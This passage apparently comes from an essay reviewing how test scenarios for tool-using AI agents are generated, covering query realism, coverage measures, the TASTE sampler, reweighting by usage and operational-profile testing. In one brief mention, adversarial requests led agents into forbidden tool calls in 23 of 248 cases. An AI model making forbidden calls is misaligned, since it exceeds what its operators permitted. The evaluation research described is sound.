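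They wanted to know when it is worth having a language model expand a query before the search. The last column of the table gives the share of queries for which the best search method used such an expansion, counting only queries where the choice of method made a clear difference. If several methods tied for best, the cheapest was used.

| Queries | Mean length in words | Well-formed sentences | Language model helped most |
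|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 21.5 | 65.3% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten as keywords | 6.5 | 38.1% | 71.6% |
| Rewritten as conversation | 14.4 | 97.5% | 63.3% |
| Real | 7.0 | 21.0% | 52.4% |

The keyword versions were almost exactly as long as real queries but closed only about a quarter of the gap in the last column, while the conversational versions were twice as long and closed more than half of it. Query length is therefore a poor guide to whether a test will give realistic results. One likely reason is that rewriting changed the wording of the generated queries but not the information they requested. A real user typed the Danish for "human anatomy", which names a topic, whereas the rewritten query "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" is a shortened question about how Impressionism differed from earlier styles.

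Hussain and Nielbo summarise their result more dramatically, writing that the generated queries suggested a need for the language model in over 90% of cases, compared with 27.8% for real ones. But 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search found nothing. According to their own counts of answered queries, that share ranged from about 21% to 38% across the generated sets, which includes the real figure. The table is therefore a better guide to the difference than their summary.

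In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate users more closely. They worked with Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace, and started from searches its visitors had made with filters such as make, price and mileage. The generated queries therefore reflected real needs, although the team gave very common searches less weight. Six language models turned these searches into typed queries, using nine kinds of prompt.

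The generated queries averaged 17.6 words. The 15,304 queries that visitors typed into the site's search box averaged 4.8, and nearly half had only one or two words, such as "BMW 330i". The generated queries were longer partly because they contained more requirements, an average of 5.1 compared with 2.4 in the typed queries, counting only the fields that the search box could interpret. People who set filters seem to specify more than people who type, so even real intents may be unsuitable if they come from a different part of the product.

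Personas didn't make the queries match real traffic, and adding a personality to the plain prompt moved them further from it. When the prompt described a personality, the queries were an average of 3.4 words longer and used "I" and "my" more often. Personas did help to train better query parsers, but Ventirozos and colleagues tested those parsers on annotators' queries, which were also long and often in the first person.

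Grammar instructions, such as to write a bare noun phrase, brought the generated queries closer to real traffic in every comparison. The queries still averaged more than 15 words, though, and the instructions seem to have made mistakes more likely. A model that drops small words to sound natural can lose the "under" in "under £5,000", which changes what the number means. A panel of language models reviewed 927 generated queries that every parser tested had misread. It judged that 38 to 42% of those written with grammar instructions no longer matched the original search, compared with 28% of those written with personality alone. These rates apply only to the hardest queries. Personas based on demographic data caused a different error, which was to add details missing from the original search. One model turned a search with no location or price into "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within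 30 miles of Doncaster".

Like language models, people with a specification to satisfy write much longer queries than a visitor who just wants a car. Nine human annotators in the study averaged 15.0 words per query when they worked from a scenario and a list of requirements, compared with 9.5 when they made up their own searches. So hiring people to write the requests won't make the requests natural if the writers work from a list of arguments.

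### Surveys and logs have biases too

Defenders of generated requests can reply that requests collected from people are an imperfect standard too. Survey answers aren't records of actual use, and Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that tired respondents may have written less than they would have typed to a chatbot. The car study had the opposite error, since even the annotators' own searches were twice as long as visitors'. Sample requests that a builder collects from people may therefore be either too long or too short.

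Logs avoid that problem but leave out requests people have given up making. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied how unhelpful replies affect later use, working at Apple with data from a smartphone assistant. They sampled one interaction from each of about 14,000 users, had reviewers judge whether the reply was helpful, and compared users who were similar in other respects. An unhelpful reply made people less likely to use the assistant again over the next few days. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about a day and was no longer significant after a week.

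A longer study of 5,000 users, which matters more for test builders, found that new users first explored what the assistant could do, then either gave up or adjusted the scope and wording of their requests to what it could handle. Xiu and colleagues conclude that logs overrepresent requests that are likely to succeed. The data are from 2021 and 2022, when assistants could do far less than they can now, but users' tendency to give up or adjust their requests doesn't depend on how good the assistant is.

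The same habit may explain some of the very short queries. People have learned over decades that a few keywords work well in a search box, and the visitors who typed "BMW 330i" may write whole sentences to an agent they expect to understand them. The retrieval studies are therefore good evidence that generated requests differ from real ones, but they don't show how long a realistic request to an agent should be.

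### What rewriting can repair

Wording is the easiest difference to fix. A model can remove the names of tools, as in TOUCAN, or turn a list of steps into a casual request, as in MCP-Bench. People still need to check the results. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and report their findings, two researchers reviewed queries that a model had made vaguer. They revised 6% to sound more natural and 8% because the model hadn't properly obscured technical terms.

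Rewriting can only partly fix requests that are unrealistically complete. Removing an argument is simple. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) uses a prompt to generate a request almost identical to the original but without the chosen arguments, followed by a clarifying question from the agent and the user's answer. This gives the agent a fair chance to recover the missing details, which RUT-Bench may not. But those details are still the tool's parameters. If a user asking to move a meeting has an unspoken wish to keep Fridays free, the model can't remove that wish as it could the date, because it was never in the request.

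Rewording a request can also change what the user is asking for, so the original reference answer no longer applies. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives agents the same computer tasks phrased as different kinds of users would request them, and examines 1,230 cases in which the agent scored lower than on the original request. In 11.2% of these cases, the user had asked to see a draft or review the work first. The agent correctly stopped for the user's review, but the checker marked the task as failed. Builders who make requests more realistic therefore also need to recheck the grading.

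Rewording requests can make them sound natural, but it can't correct how often each topic appears. Rewording a thousand questions about thesis procedures would not have revealed that students wanted the academic calendar. A builder has to learn from people how often they ask about each topic.

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before launch; these don't need formal annotation. If 7.5% of queries concern the academic calendar, the chance that none of 50 independent queries would be about it is $0.925^{50} \approx 2\%$. A sample this small won't measure proportions precisely or find rare needs, but it would have exposed the largest gaps in the Warsaw test before anyone chose a search method.

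## Whether important uses of the tools go untested

A few dozen real requests can show which topics are popular, but they exercise only a fraction of what the tools can do. Keren and colleagues argue that scenarios written from a story have a similar weakness. The writer imagines a customer and then works out the tool calls without considering the range of possible sequences, so the benchmark contains whichever combinations happened to come up. Their method, TASTE, starts by sampling sequences of tool calls.

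### Four kinds of coverage

To judge that argument, it helps to be exact about what a set of scenarios covers. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, give a definition that works for any kind of coverage. If $X$ is the set of scenarios, $O$ a list of things to cover and $W(x,\omega)$ the rule for deciding whether scenario $x$ covers item $\omega$, then

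$$\text{Cov}(X,O,W) = \frac{\left|\{\omega \in O : \exists x \in X,\ W(x,\omega)\}\right|}{|O|}.$$

The list can consist of tools, classes of parameter values, tool sequences or intents, and the results can differ greatly depending on which is used. Suppose each of the calendar agent's four tools has five classes of parameter values, for a total of 20, and the sequences are the 12 ordered pairs of different tools. Suppose also that ten people each name something they want from a calendar assistant. Three want something no tool can do, such as warning everybody about a late arrival, and nobody wants to share a calendar. Four invented test sets might score as follows.

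| Scenarios | Tools | Parameter classes | Pairs of tools | Intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple request per tool | 4 of 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| One simple request per parameter class | 4 of 4 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| One request per pair of tools | 4 of 4 | 4 of 20 | 12 of 12 | 5 of 10 |
| One request per person | 3 of 4 | 6 of 20 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 10 |

A builder can work out the first three lists from the specification, but the intents have to come from people. A result of 10 out of 10 therefore means only that the test covers what these ten people mentioned.

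Real test sets show the same pattern. *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (2025) compared test generators on older chatbots, whose developers declare the kinds of request ("intents") and the kinds of value ("entities") that the chatbot recognises. On a currency converter, two generators tested at least one value of every entity but only 66% of the intents. Each wrote 39 tests, while another generator covered the same share of intents with 17.

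A measure's name can also be misleading. EnterpriseSynth's "Intent Coverage", for example, counts API operations, so it measures tool coverage rather than coverage of user intents.

The rule $W$ matters as much as the list. Kahani and Bagherzadeh study systems in which several agents divide the work, and they count a tool as covered only if the right agent calls it during a run. Their generator aimed scenarios at each of 75 permitted pairings of an agent with a tool, with a limited number of retries, but only 54 of the pairings occurred. Counting the pairings that the scenarios targeted would have given 100%. For a tool that an agent must not use, they require the run to contain a recorded refusal, block or attempt, because an agent that never called the tool may not have been prompted to. Their adversarial requests led to forbidden calls in 23 of 248 cases.

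### How TASTE samples sequences

TASTE extends τ²-bench, with its airline, shop and telephone-support settings. It builds each sequence with an n-gram model, which chooses the next tool by looking only at the last few, in this case two. The model keeps two tables of counts. $C^+$ records which tools followed which in sequences that a language model judged plausible, and $C^-$ does the same for sequences judged implausible. For a tool $t$ after the two tools $c$, out of a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$,

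$$S^{\pm}(t \mid c) = \frac{C^{\pm}(c,t) + \lambda_0}{\sum_{t'} C^{\pm}(c,t') + |\mathcal{T}|\lambda_0}, \qquad P(t \mid c) \propto \left(\frac{S^{+}(t \mid c)}{S^{-}(t \mid c)^{\lambda_{\text{neg}}}}\right)^{T(k)}.$$

$S^+$ is roughly how often $t$ came next in plausible sequences, and $S^-$ is roughly how often it came next in implausible ones. The constant $\lambda_0$, set to 0.1, gives a small chance to tools that have never appeared in that position. The constant $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$, set to 1, controls how much the implausible sequences count. The exponent $T(k)$ starts at 3 and falls towards 1 as the number of attempts $k$ grows.

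Suppose the calendar agent has just set the time zone and found a free slot. The next tool was `move_event` in eight of ten plausible sequences and one of ten implausible ones. Setting the time zone again came next in none of the plausible sequences and five of the implausible ones. Each of the other two tools came next in one plausible sequence and two implausible ones. With an exponent of 1, the model picks `move_event` 87% of the time and sets the time zone again 0.2% of the time. With an exponent of 3, it picks `move_event` almost always, so the sampler explores more freely as training goes on if the exponent is lowered.

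Keren and colleagues first fill the tables from the benchmark's existing tasks. The model then makes 3,000 attempts at new sequences of up to 15 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash judges each new one. If the judge accepts a sequence, every three-tool stretch in it goes into $C^+$. If the judge rejects it, only the stretches ending in a tool it flagged go into $C^-$, so one bad step doesn't count against the rest of the sequence.

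In the airline setting, the judge accepted 6.7% of sequences drawn completely at random and 86.7% of those from the trained model. Random combination therefore rarely works for sequences of this length, and the counts solve that problem with little computation. But the 86.7% measures how well the sampler has learned to produce sequences the judge accepts, so it is useful only if the judge is right.

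The trained model next produces 2,000 different sequences, and a clustering algorithm divides them into as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks. The most central sequence in each group becomes a task. The distance between two sequences is the lowest total score for turning one into the other by inserting, deleting or replacing calls. Each insertion or deletion adds 1. A replacement adds 0.33 if the two tools do similar things, such as searching for direct flights and for flights with one stop, 0.66 if both only read data or both change it, and 1 otherwise. Near-duplicates therefore end up in the same group, and choosing central sequences keeps out the strangest ones.

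### From a sequence to a difficult task

A language model invents a customer whose wishes lead to the chosen calls in the chosen order, and then creates the database records those calls need. A program checks that the calls run, and a model checks the task against the company's policy. Finally, a verifier agent attempts the task, with the reference calls as hints, shuffled and with some arguments masked. The hints might show that a certificate must be sent, for example, but the agent has to find out the recipient and amount from the conversation.

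Keren and colleagues tested this check on original τ²-bench tasks that reviewers had since corrected or left alone. It rejected all eight faulty airline tasks and, judging by the reported rates, seven of the nine faulty shop tasks. It also rejected 25% of the sound airline tasks and 17% of the sound shop tasks. This is a good result, because a hint that names a forbidden action might lead the verifier to take it, which could easily have made the check too lenient. The researchers also read the 15 finished tasks that no tested agent had solved and found them all sound.

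A last step makes the tasks harder without changing the reference calls. In the original version of one airline task, Liam Cohen gives his reservation numbers when asked, names the flights he wants and pays with the card on file. In the harder version, he tells the agent to find the reservations itself, insists on a card that isn't in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50. The step can also add decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no seats left.

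The result, $\tau^c$-Bench, has 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 114 telephone tasks, the same numbers as the original. It cost $725 to generate.

### How much broader the new tasks are

The table compares the reference answers of the corrected original tasks with those of the new tasks. Type-token ratio is the number of distinct sequences of adjacent calls divided by the total number of such sequences, averaged over sequence lengths of two to six calls. A ratio of 1 would mean that no sequence occurs twice.

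| | Airline, original | Airline, new | Shop, original | Shop, new | Telephone, original | Telephone, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of calls | 2.84 | 11.36 | 4.82 | 10.66 | 4.53 | 6.50 |
| Different sequences | 30 | 50 | 75 | 114 | 94 | 114 |
| Different adjacent pairs | 20 | 133 | 65 | 127 | 57 | 279 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The original airline tasks are clearly narrow. The 50 tasks share 30 tool sequences and use only 20 of the 196 possible ordered pairs of the 14 tools. Many of those pairs make no sense, but it would be surprising if only 20 made sense. People wrote these tasks by hand, so their narrowness supports Keren and colleagues' complaint about starting from a story, although the writers also knew the tools.

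Some of the improvement comes from length, since the new airline answers are four times as long and were bound to contain more pairs. Distinct pairs as a share of all adjacent pairs rose only from 20% to 26% in the airline and fell from 15% to 12% in the shop. The gain is much more convincing for longer combinations. For runs of four calls, the distinct share rose from 42% to 94% in the airline and from 39% to 78% in the shop.

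Keren and colleagues also examined how agents solved the tasks, taking the shortest successful run for each, or the reference answer if no agent had succeeded. In the telephone setting, the original tasks gave 107 different sequences and the new ones 102. The new runs contained more varied short combinations, but the original tasks, which a program had assembled from small faults, already had little repetition.

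A simpler method, asking a model to write the sequences directly, might achieve part of the gain. Keren and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, write 100 airline sequences and compared them with 100 of the same lengths from TASTE. TASTE's set had 68 different sequences and a type-token ratio of 0.84, compared with 56 and 0.49 for the model's set. But the model spread its calls slightly more evenly over the individual tools, so a team that looked only at how often each tool appeared would have preferred the model's set, even though its sequences were more repetitive.

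### What lowered the scores

Keren and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82–0.94 on the original benchmark and 0.28–0.61 on theirs. They conclude that high scores on the old tasks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. A saturated test has become too easy to distinguish between good agents.

The two ranges aren't quite comparable. The 0.28 is the share of airline tasks that the agent passed on all three attempts, while the 0.82 is its score on a single attempt. With GPT-5.2 playing the user, the agent's single-attempt score fell from 0.82 to 0.56 on airline tasks, from 0.87 to 0.55 on shop tasks and from 0.94 to 0.61 on telephone tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash as the user, its airline score fell from 0.72 to 0.34. These are still large drops, although other agents lost less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, lost 11% to 19% of its original score. All the tested agents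 run on models that newer ones have since overtaken.

The drops could reflect added difficulty more than broader coverage, because the new tasks also have longer answers, evasive users and decoys. In the airline and shop settings, Keren and colleagues ran two agents on the tasks before and after the last step, which raises difficulty, and that step alone lowered success rates by 36 to 55%. Gemini 3 Flash's total fall in those settings, with the same simulated user, was 53% and 50%, so the last step could account for most or all of it. When GPT-5.2 wrote the harder versions, the drop was only 16 to 37%, and Keren and colleagues chose Gemini for the benchmark because its versions were harder.

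Keren and colleagues give more direct evidence in an appendix, where they also apply TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. For AppWorld they report scores at each stage, which the table gives as the percentage of tasks completed in a single run.

| Agent | Original tasks (24) | New tasks before the last step (50) | New tasks after it (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
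| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.0 |

Before the last step, tasks built from sampled sequences were about as easy as the originals for Claude and easier for the other three. These figures give no evidence that new combinations of tools caused the agents' difficulties. However, the samples are small, and the tasks at that stage are deliberately unambiguous, so they may hide a weakness that would appear if the same sequences came with ordinary, less explicit requests.

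Applying the last step to the original τ²-bench tasks as well would have largely separated the two causes. If evasive users and decoys lowered scores just as much on those tasks, the new sequences would have added little difficulty. Length would still need a separate check, because agents scored 13 to 20 percentage points lower on new tasks with long answers than on new tasks with short ones.

Broad coverage is still useful, because an agent that mishandles a rare combination will pass any test that leaves it out, and a tester can't know in advance which combinations are harmless. But the fall from 0.82–0.94 isn't evidence that the old benchmark missed such failures.

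### Whether anyone needs the new sequences

TASTE's judge decides whether a realistic scenario could lead to a sequence of calls. Its instructions include "uncommon is fine" and "err toward acceptance". This test is easy to pass, because a language model can usually think of a reason for a list of calls, as ToolBench's cat party showed.

One of the shop tasks shows the difference. Alice Vance wants to change her address, pay for an order with a gift card and cancel another order, all of which customers do. She also asks for the list of product categories three times, the second time in case she missed something and the third because she "accidentally closed the previous one". Later she asks what three items at $45.50 each would cost. No one designing a shop assistant from customers' needs would include the third request for the list, which is there because the sampled sequence contained the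 same tool three times.

The harder version of the task mentions the categories only once, but the reference answer keeps all the original calls. The grader checks only the final state of the data, so an agent can pass without listing the categories. The coverage figures for the reference answers therefore include some calls that neither the user nor the grader requires.

Keren and colleagues say that a benchmark should reflect common patterns of tool use, not arbitrary combinations. But their measures favour variety, because a type-token ratio is highest when nothing repeats. If most travellers look up a booking, search for another flight and then change the booking, a realistic test set would contain that sequence many times and score badly. A low ratio alone doesn't show whether the tests were written lazily or customers just want similar things.

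### A weather tool that never came up

API-driven generation can leave gaps even in the simplest kind of coverage. *De l'outil au scénario* (Gallot and Jourdain, 2026) presents a generator and applies it to delhIA, an agent with seven tools that use data from Météo-France, the French weather service. The generator first calls each tool to determine what it actually accepts and returns. It then builds a graph that links one tool to another if the first produces something the second can use, such as map coordinates. A language model estimates how likely each step is, and a random walk through the graph picks sequences of tools. Another model turns these sequences into conversations with arguments and results from real calls, and a critic rejects conversations that make no sense or contain invented values.

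The 50 accepted scenarios used six of the seven tools. The unused tool, `warning_dictionary`, explains weather phenomena and the colours of weather warnings. The language model had given it a 4% chance of being the next tool after a user's message, and Gallot and Jourdain attribute its absence to that low figure. At 4%, though, about five of the 135 scenarios the critic reviewed should have opened with the tool. The limits on length or the critic may have removed some.

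Someone thinking about the public would write down "What does an orange warning mean?" as one of their first questions. Whatever the cause, none of the accepted scenarios used the relevant tool, even though the generator had direct access to it. This gap is easy to find and fix when there are only seven tools, but Agent Seer left many of Illustrator's 64 tools unused even after a prompt named the missing ones.

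The scenarios included in the test exercised the tools less than intended. Each of three models fully completed only 4 of the 50 scenarios, and GPT-4o made an average of 2.4 calls, compared with the expected 5.7. Gallot and Jourdain acknowledge that the agents may be poor or the benchmark too demanding, and that finding out which requires checking a sample by hand. They also say that their sampling can't guarantee coverage of real use.

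### Steering generation towards the gaps

Generators that start from documents instead of tools can test a much narrower range of uses. *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a problem it calls intent collapse, in which scenarios written in one pass from documents about an agent concentrate on the most prominent topic and leave most of the agent's abilities untested. If a calendar agent's manual were mostly about moving meetings, nearly every scenario would involve moving a meeting.

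The paper's system, Scenario Studio, starts with a map of everything the agent is supposed to handle. It generates scenarios in rounds, records which parts of the map they reach, and targets the remaining parts in the next round. For a general support assistant with at least seven families of intents, its scenarios covered 86.6% of 127 reference queries, compared with 15.7% for DeepEval's Synthesizer, an existing generator.

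Much of that difference may come from the weakness of DeepEval's approach. Scenario Studio beat direct prompting of GPT-5.2 by 14.9 percentage points. If that lead is measured from the same 86.6%, prompting alone covered about 72%. Tracking coverage gaps would then have helped, but by far less than the comparison with DeepEval suggests. The paper also tested a ride-booking agent with 106 reference queries, but reports statistically significant gains only for the support assistant. That fits its explanation, because an agent with one main job has fewer topics for the tests to miss.

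The significance of the 86.6% depends on where the reference queries came from. If they came from real users, it measures how well a map of the agent's abilities anticipates what people want. If the developers wrote them from the same description of the agent that the method works through, the method has a built-in advantage.

Tests that start from users' needs can also be systematic. *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (2024) begins with intents such as cancelling an order. A language model writes the procedure that a support agent should follow for each intent, and the pipeline converts it into a graph of possible conversations. It then samples paths through the graph so that the tests include the different branches, such as an order that has already shipped. Within each intent, this is as methodical as TASTE. However, a language model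 also supplied the list of intents, and sampling paths can't add an intent that is missing from the list.

A test set can cover every topic and still miss some of the ways a request can turn out. *CoverSynth* (2026), which generates tests for document search, notes that checking each question separately doesn't show that the whole set covers the intended workload. Its tests are therefore meant to cover failure modes as well as intents, kinds of user and parts of the document collection. Two earlier test sets it examines contain only answerable questions, so they don't test refusals or requests for clarification.

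## What a score from each kind of scenario estimates

Two teams can test the same agent on faultless scenarios and report scores 20 points apart, because one spread its scenarios evenly over the tools and the other sampled what users ask for. Suppose people make $K$ types of request. Let $s_i$ be the agent's success rate on type $i$, averaged over repeated runs, and let $q_i$ be that type's share of real requests. The success rate that users experience is

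$$S_{\text{use}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i s_i,$$

whereas a test with the same number of scenarios for each type estimates the plain mean,

$$S_{\text{even}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i.$$

Statisticians call the quantity a study tries to estimate its estimand. Scenarios built from available APIs and scenarios built from user intent have different estimands. Writing more scenarios of each kind brings each score closer to its own estimand, but it won't make the two scores agree.

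### Two calendar agents

The figures in this example are invented, and the usage shares differ slightly from those in the earlier calendar example.

| Type of request | Share of use | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an event | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| Find a free slot | 25% | 90% | 80% |
| Share a calendar | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Set the time zone | 5% | 35% | 80% |
| **Even average** | | **65%** | **80%** |
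| **Weighted by use** | | **85.25%** | **80%** |

A company that looked at the even average would choose B, but its users would succeed more often with A. The gap between an agent's two scores is

$$S_{\text{use}} - S_{\text{even}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(q_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)\left(s_i - S_{\text{even}}\right).$$

This comes to 20.25 points for A and zero for B. About half of A's total comes from moving events, which is the most common request and the one A handles best. An even spread therefore doesn't bias the average if the agent handles every type equally well, or if a type's popularity has nothing to do with its difficulty. Developers probably work hardest on popular requests, which would make the even average too low. But in the Warsaw study, the search systems did worse on the students' queries, which were concentrated on a few pages, so the error could be in either direction.

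Neither average includes requests that the four tools can't fulfil, such as the one to warn everybody about a late arrival. Suppose these make up 20% of all requests, and that A properly declines 30% of them and B 90%. Then

$$A: 0.8 \times 85.25 + 0.2 \times 30 = 74.2\%, \qquad B: 0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 90 = 82\%.$$

B is now the better agent, and would be whenever such requests made up more than about 8% of the total. The even average also put B ahead, but only by luck, since it didn't measure how either agent declines a request.

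### What reweighting can repair

A team whose test is spread evenly across types can still estimate the success rate in actual use by measuring the rate for each type and weighting it by that type's share of usage. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, recommend this for spacecraft software, which behaves differently during launch, orbit and landing. If the reliability within each phase stays the same, a new mission needs new weights but no new tests.

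If the calendar agents were likewise deployed to executive assistants whose requests split 30, 20, 40 and 10% across the four types, A would succeed on 66% of requests and B on 80%. A's score of 85.25% would be a poor guide to its performance for these assistants. Strigini and Littlewood warn that an average profile may describe no actual user.

Reweighting also doesn't make A's score less precise in this example. The score has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 3.2 points with 100 scenarios spread evenly and then reweighted, compared with 3.5 points with 100 scenarios drawn at random from use. For time-zone requests alone, the even spread includes 25 scenarios and has a standard error of 9.5 points, while the random draw includes about five and has a standard error of about 21 points. A team that knows the usage shares may therefore be better off spreading its scenarios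 evenly.

However, the scenarios within each type have to resemble real requests of that type. Suppose every test request to move an event names the event and the new time, while half of the real ones leave the agent to work these out. If A succeeds on only 60% of the vaguer requests, its true success rate for moving events is 77.5%, and its overall success rate in use is 74.75%, not 85.25%. The team would need to add vaguer requests to the test to correct this, because changing the weight on moving events wouldn't.

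Weighting also can't help with a type of request that has no scenarios. If a team knew that the tools couldn't fulfil 20% of requests but hadn't tested any of those, it could conclude only that A's overall success rate was between 68.2% and 88.2%, and B's between 64% and 84%. It couldn't tell which agent was better. Anyone who tries to reweight a benchmark whose builders discarded all such requests has the same problem.

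The weights can be wrong too. If the true shares were 50, 30, 12 and 8%, A would score 82.1%, and its lead over B on requests the tools can handle would shrink from 5.25 points to 2.1. In theory, bad enough errors in the usage shares can make the estimate completely wrong. Strigini and Littlewood don't think testers have enough experience to know in advance which errors are harmless, though they note that some researchers expect these errors to matter little in practice.

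### Rare requests and costly failures

Sampling from use has the opposite weakness, which is that it can miss rare requests. If a type makes up 1% of requests, a test with 100 independently drawn scenarios has a $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ chance of missing it. With 300 scenarios the chance falls to about 5%, but the test would still have only about three of that type, far too few to estimate a success rate. Methods that seek out unusual cases, such as TASTE, reduce the risk of missing rare requests.

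Whether that matters depends on what a failure costs. If $c_i$ is the cost of failing on type $i$, the expected loss per request is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i(1-s_i)c_i.$$

Suppose 1% of requests are to share a calendar with somebody outside the company, and the agent gets half of them wrong, exposing private meetings. Suppose each such mistake costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, and the agent fails on 15% of everything else. The rare request then accounts for about 77% of the expected loss. Perfecting it would raise the overall success rate by only half a percentage point, so a team that watched that rate alone might never bother. (The costs and failure rates are again invented.)

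Sampling from use can still cover rare requests. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) says testers must first describe the whole population of uses, including "the infrequent and exceptional", and how often each occurs. They can then test some parts more heavily. Strigini and Littlewood give an example in which 1% of inputs belong to a troublesome group and 10% of that group cause failures. A test of 1,000 inputs in their true proportions would include 10 from the group, with a 35% chance that none of them would fail. They suggest testing perhaps 100 from the group, then giving its results a weight of 1% when calculating the overall failure rate.

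They warn that adding tests where the tester expects failures can backfire if those expectations are wrong. The warning doesn't apply when the tester adds tests because a function's failures would be harmful. In that case they recommend a stricter reliability target for that function, which requires more tests.

They also let testers pick individual cases by hand, as long as those cases stay out of the reliability estimate. Likewise, a team that adds last month's customer complaints to a sample of real requests should leave the complaints out of the estimate.

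### Operational profiles

Software engineers had this argument long before language-model agents existed. John Musa, who had managed software projects at Bell Labs, set out one side in a 1993 article on operational profiles, which list everything a system does and the probability of each operation. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa later explained how to turn a profile into a test, using a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. The team assigned 85 of its 500 test cases (17%) to processing fax calls.

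The profile can have more than one entry per function. In slides from a course on the method, Musa (1999) lists answered voice calls (18%) separately from unanswered ones (17%), both for subscribers without a pager. A calendar team could list detailed and vague requests to move an event as two entries.

Within each operation, though, Musa divides the inputs into classes that the software should process differently, such as local numbers, and chooses among the classes with equal probability. He also adjusts how often the test runs each operation to allow for critical ones. His method therefore combines sampling from use with something very like the parameter grid in TAI3, and the raw pass rate isn't purely an estimate of success in use.

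Musa based his case on experience in industry. According to Strigini and Littlewood, he reported that 20% of one system's operations accounted for 90% of its use, and 20% of its faults for 95% of its failures. He also reported that testing the busiest operations first made the system reliable sooner. Customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major release. But this compares two releases of one product after the team had adopted a whole package of practices, so it doesn't show how much the profile contributed.

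Musa also argues that a rough profile is far better than none, and that the figures are easier to find than testers expect, for example in the business case for a new product. He estimated that developing a profile takes about two person-months on average for a project with ten developers over 18 months. A rough profile is probably good enough for deciding what to test first, since it only has to put the operations in approximately the right order. But an estimate of the failure rate depends on each operation's share of use, and Strigini and Littlewood warn that predictions about how people will use a new system are often wrong.

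### Finding faults or estimating reliability

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares operational testing, which is Musa's kind, with debug testing. In operational testing, the tester samples inputs with the probabilities they have in use. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures, either by systematically covering the specification or the code or by choosing inputs that seem likely to cause them. Most API-driven generation is closer to debug testing.

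Frankl and colleagues ask which method leaves the program more reliable once the team has repaired every failure it found. They group inputs into failure regions, each of which a single repair removes. Let $f_j$ be the probability that an input in real use falls in region $j$, and $d_j$ the probability that a debug test does. After $T$ tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure rate in use is

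$$\sum_j f_j(1-d_j)^T \ \text{ with debug testing}, \qquad \sum_j f_j(1-f_j)^T \ \text{ with operational testing}.$$

Debug testing improves a program more than testing that samples ordinary use if it is more likely to hit every failure region (a set of inputs that make the program fail). It can improve the program less if it finds many failures that users would rarely encounter. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which the tester keeps finding and repairing faults while the program hardly improves.

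In one of their numerical examples, a program has one large failure region, which 1% of real inputs hit, and five small ones, each hit by 0.1%. Both testers run six tests. The debug tester aims one test at each region and has a 50% chance of hitting each small one but a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

| Result after six tests and repairs | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 96.9% | 8.7% |
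| Chance that the failure rate is now 1% or less | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Expected failure rate (1.5% before testing) | 1.24% | 1.44% |

The debug tester almost always finds something but is less likely to reach the 1% target. On average it still leaves a slightly better program, so even this example has no clear winner.

Which method does better can also depend on the number of tests. In another example, debug testing is ahead after 400 tests, but operational testing catches up at about 1,318. After 10,000 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.19% with debug testing and 0.07% with operational testing. When a program is already extremely reliable, though, operational testing will hardly ever trigger one of its remaining failures. Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing is then the only hope of improving the program, although it can't show how reliable the improved program is.

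Frankl and colleagues proved that either method can do better within a simple model, but they didn't measure how often each one does better on real programs. Their model assumes that testers notice every failure, that each repair removes one failure region without creating new failures, and that the same input always gives the same result. Language-model agents give different results from run to run, and a new instruction that fixes one kind of request can easily break another. The model also treats all failures as equally serious. I take their results as a warning against judging a test by how many failures it finds, but not as a guide to how many scenarios of each kind to write.

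More generally, they argue that if testers choose inputs in any way other than sampling from actual use, the failure rate in the test "bears no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use. Reweighting the results by scenario type can restore the relation, but only if testers know each type's share of actual use and the scenarios within each type are representative.

Miranda and Bertolino tried to combine the two approaches in a measure called operational coverage, which accounts for how often users exercise each part of a program. On three programs, it mostly had a moderate correlation with the probability that the next test would pass. This gives more reason to use it than plain coverage to predict performance in use, but a moderate correlation isn't enough for it to replace an estimate of the failure rate.

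### Which conclusions each kind of scenario supports

Whether a score estimates success in use depends on how the builder sampled the scenarios, even when they start from users. WildToolBench drew on real logs, but Gemini 2.0 Thinking's overall score on it equals the mean of its scores on the four types of task. The overall score therefore gives each type equal weight, much as an average over four tools would give each tool equal weight.

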